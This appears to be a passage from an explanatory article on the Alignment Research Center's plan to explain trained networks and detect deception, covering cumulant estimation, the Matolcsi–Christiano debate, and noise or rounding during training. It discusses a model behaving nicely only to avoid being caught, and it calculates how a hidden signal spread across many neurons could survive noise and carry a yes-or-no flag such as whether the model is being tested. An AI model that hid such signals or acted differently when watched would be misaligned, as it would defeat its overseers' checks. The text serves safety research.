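ARC's method describes f directly instead of tracking the hidden neurons. It approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials such as x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, which are uncorrelated with one another when x follows a standard normal distribution. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, which is a table with d indices, each running from 1 to n₀. ARC calls this tensor ש_d, after the Hebrew letter shin. The advice consists of these tensors.

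In the example, ש₂ is an n₀-by-n₀ matrix with a 1 in row 1, column 2, another in row 2, column 1, and zeros everywhere else. All the other tensors are zero. When only ש₂ matters, the kth cumulant of f for k ≥ 2 is

½ (k − 1)! tr(ש₂^k)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This gives 1, 0 and 6 for the second, third and fourth cumulants, as it should. If ש₂ were instead a random symmetric matrix that gave f the same variance, the fourth cumulant would be about 24/n₀, or only 0.024 with 1,000 inputs. Training made it 250 times as large by putting all the weight into one pair of inputs.

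E could update the tensors during training because they are linear in the second-layer weights. Each hidden neuron contributes its second-layer weight times a fixed tensor that depends only on its first-layer weights, so when SGD changes the second-layer weight, the contribution changes in proportion.

Doing this exactly is too slow. It takes about n₁n₀^d operations per training example, while the training step itself takes about n₁n₀, so with 1,000 inputs, updating ש₂ would take 1,000 times as long as training. But in a very wide random layer, the sum over neurons is close to an average that depends only on the training example and its error, and E could calculate that average without going through the neurons. The approximation is good when the tensor has far fewer entries than the layer has neurons. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, it is good for ש₁ and ש₂ but borderline for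 ש₃, which has a million entries.

ARC says only that it believes E can learn the tensors in parallel with SGD. It also says the advice can hold all the tensors the estimator needs if the estimator has to compete with fewer than n₁ samples.

The unsolved step was computing the cumulants from the tensors. In general, the kth cumulant is a sum over all the ways to link k copies of the tensors by matching their indices. A matrix has two indices, so copies of ש₂ can only form a ring, which is why a single trace was enough above. Tensors with three indices can be linked in many more ways, with 2 connected patterns for four copies and 91 for ten. Tensors of different degrees can also be linked to each other, and since there is no highest degree, the sum is infinite.

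If the hidden layer is far wider than the input, the estimator can approximate this sum by brute force in the time allowed. For narrower layers, ARC was looking for shortcuts. A pattern can contribute much only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how strongly the tensor can stretch its inputs. The estimator could therefore drop a pattern as soon as it reached a tensor with a small norm. ARC reported substantial progress on this step in 2025 but no complete solution, and warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

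The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main published result since then is for random networks. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would be a rule for updating the advice after each gradient step. Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as an open problem and think solving it will probably require access to the training history.

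Even a complete solution for the trained second layer would leave out feature learning. When the first layer is also trained, each neuron's contribution is no longer fixed, and the average over random neurons no longer applies.

### What should an explanation spend its capacity on?

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued in 2025 that nobody knows how to decide what an explanation should cover. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the network explains that fact further. We have to leave some facts like this unexplained. But if we also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a plain fact about the data, the explanation won't show whether the model behaves nicely only to avoid being caught.

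At the time, ARC planned to score explanations with a loss function and have an algorithm explain the most important things first, using limited compute. Matolcsi objected that nobody could say what this loss function should reward. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A loss function that rewards deeper explanations might make the algorithm use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. The algorithm could then run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception.

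Matolcsi also noted that an AI company may want to keep adapting a model it first trained years ago without running an explaining algorithm. He thought ARC would then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

Paul Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires choosing what to explain. The advice should describe all the structure the model learned, so a network with a trillion parameters would come with advice of roughly a trillion parameters. The advice omits unstructured detail, which is unlimited. The estimator handles that detail by computing, and its answers improve with more time.

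For example, ARC used to think it might have to accept the value of a queen in chess as a plain fact. Now it wants to predict how much a network's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, and to do this more accurately than playing a batch of games would. Some questions would need a little extra advice. If someone picks one chess position out of 1,024 because the network plays strangely there, the choice contains 10 bits of information, so the estimator may need about 10 more bits of advice to answer questions about that position.

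On this view, the leftover weights need no explanation as long as they contain no learned structure. The estimator still has the actual weights and never has to replace them with fresh noise.

Christiano's reply largely removes the allocation problem for systems with precisely defined inputs, such as board games. But as he acknowledges, it also makes the task much harder, because the advice now has to capture everything the model learned.

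For models trained on real-world data, someone still has to choose which facts about the world to include in an explanation. Christiano would learn these facts by making predictions, much as the model does, and would prefer simple facts to complicated ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to store. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that prefers simple facts would not adopt it. He argues that learning everything needed to predict the model's loss would capture at least everything the model could have learned. But this argument doesn't rule out an explanation that includes too much, which was Matolcsi's worry.

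In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He defines these goals as three achievements together:

- finding explanations for trained models' behavior automatically and efficiently;
- doing the same for models trained on real-world data, while separating facts about the environment from the workings of the model;
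- using the explanations to make estimates as good as ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling can't realistically settle.

The 10% is therefore neither the probability that explanations exist, which he considers very likely, nor the probability that ARC's work is useful in some smaller way. He estimates that a few years of the work might reduce a 20% risk of an AI takeover to 19.6%. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi put the chance of the full plan working at about zero.

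### Adding noise during training

The opposite approach is to make small correlations useless to the network, so that nobody has to find them. This idea came up in an online discussion of the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote for small transformers. A commenter first asked whether they had tried replacing the leftover in their network with random noise. One of the researchers said they had, and that the error bound was about four standard deviations worse for the actual leftover than for random replacements. This was probably because the training data made large numbers matter more than small ones. The leftover therefore did not behave quite like independent noise, even in this tiny network.

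The commenter then suggested adding known random noise to every neuron, or between layers, both during training and whenever the model runs. A penalty on large weights or activations would stop the network from making its signals so large that the noise no longer mattered. Any real mechanism would then have to be stronger than the noise, so an unexplained part weaker than the noise could safely count as structureless.

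This works for a mechanism that relies on a single neuron but can fail for one spread over many. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A hidden signal shifts every neuron by just 0.03, in a direction that matches the sign of a later neuron's weight. If those weights are all 0.01 in size, the later neuron receives

- 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3 from the signal;
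- √10,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 1 from the noise.

The signal is 33 times weaker than the noise in each neuron, but three times stronger than the noise in the later neuron's sum.

The noise does limit how much information such a signal can carry. By Claude Shannon's formula for noisy channels, the whole layer can transmit at most about 6.5 bits per input in this way:

(10,000/2) × log₂(1 + 0.03²) ≈ 6.5

That is far too little for a complicated hidden computation but plenty for a yes-or-no signal, such as whether the model is being tested.

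Noise can even encourage correlations. If the penalty limits the size of each activation, the easiest way to protect a feature from noise is to copy it to many neurons and average them. Networks also respond to noise by strengthening their signals. When Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network in the 2000s to compress documents into short codes, they added noise to the code neurons. The network learned to push those neurons almost fully on or off, so the noise hardly affected them.

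The proposal is sounder if we compare the noise with the leftover's total effect on a layer rather than its effect on each neuron. Suppose that, on a given input, the leftover shifts a layer's activations by a total length D, meaning that the squares of the shifts add up to D². If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the rest of the network is the same, an event with probability p without the leftover has a probability of at most

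Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + D)

with it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. This holds however the leftover is correlated with the data or the later layers. For a one-in-a-billion event and 10,000 neurons, the limits are:

| Shift per neuron | Total shift D | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.03 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
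| 0.06 | 6 | 1 in 2 |

The guarantee is strong only if the shift per neuron is about a thousandth of the noise. More noise would strengthen it, but would also obscure the signals the network needs.

Researchers already use this kind of guarantee against adversarial examples. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) trained an image classifier on noisy images and classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. They could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of the test images under any change with a total length below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. But they added the noise to the images and did not study whether training had left correlations in the weights.

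### Coarse rounding

The commenter also mentioned rounding the weights during training, but thought the effect would be harder to analyze because rounding limits the information in each weight rather than along each path through the network.

Small correlated changes can survive rounding even when the rounding step is much larger than each change. In the earlier 4096-by-4096 matrix, the starting weights follow a bell curve with typical size 1/64, and the learned pattern's entries are all 1/4096 in size. If we round every weight to the nearest multiple of 1/64, each step is 64 times as large as the pattern's entries. The starting weights are spread out between the multiples, so about one in 64 is close enough to a rounding boundary for the pattern to move it across. As a result, about 64 of each neuron's 4,096 weights change by 1/64, all in the direction that matches the training input. On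 that input, these changes together shift the neuron by about 1, as the pattern did before rounding. If we kept only the sign of each weight and gave them all a size of 1/64, about 80% of the effect would survive.

Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value after every training step erases any update smaller than half the gap between allowed values. A pattern made of such tiny updates therefore never builds up, but much of ordinary learning is lost too. Suyog Gupta and co-authors (2015) trained image classifiers with 16-bit numbers and got nearly normal accuracy when they rounded up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Rounding to the nearest value did worse. Random rounding works because it preserves small updates on average, but this also preserves the correlations among them.

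More recent methods round the weights whenever the network runs but keep a precise copy for training to update. Shuming Ma and co-authors (2024) used this approach to train language models in which almost every weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Their model with 3 billion weights predicted text about as well as an ordinary model of the same size. Such a model must store most of what it has learned in which weights take which of the three values, so even extremely coarse rounding still allows extensive correlations between weights.
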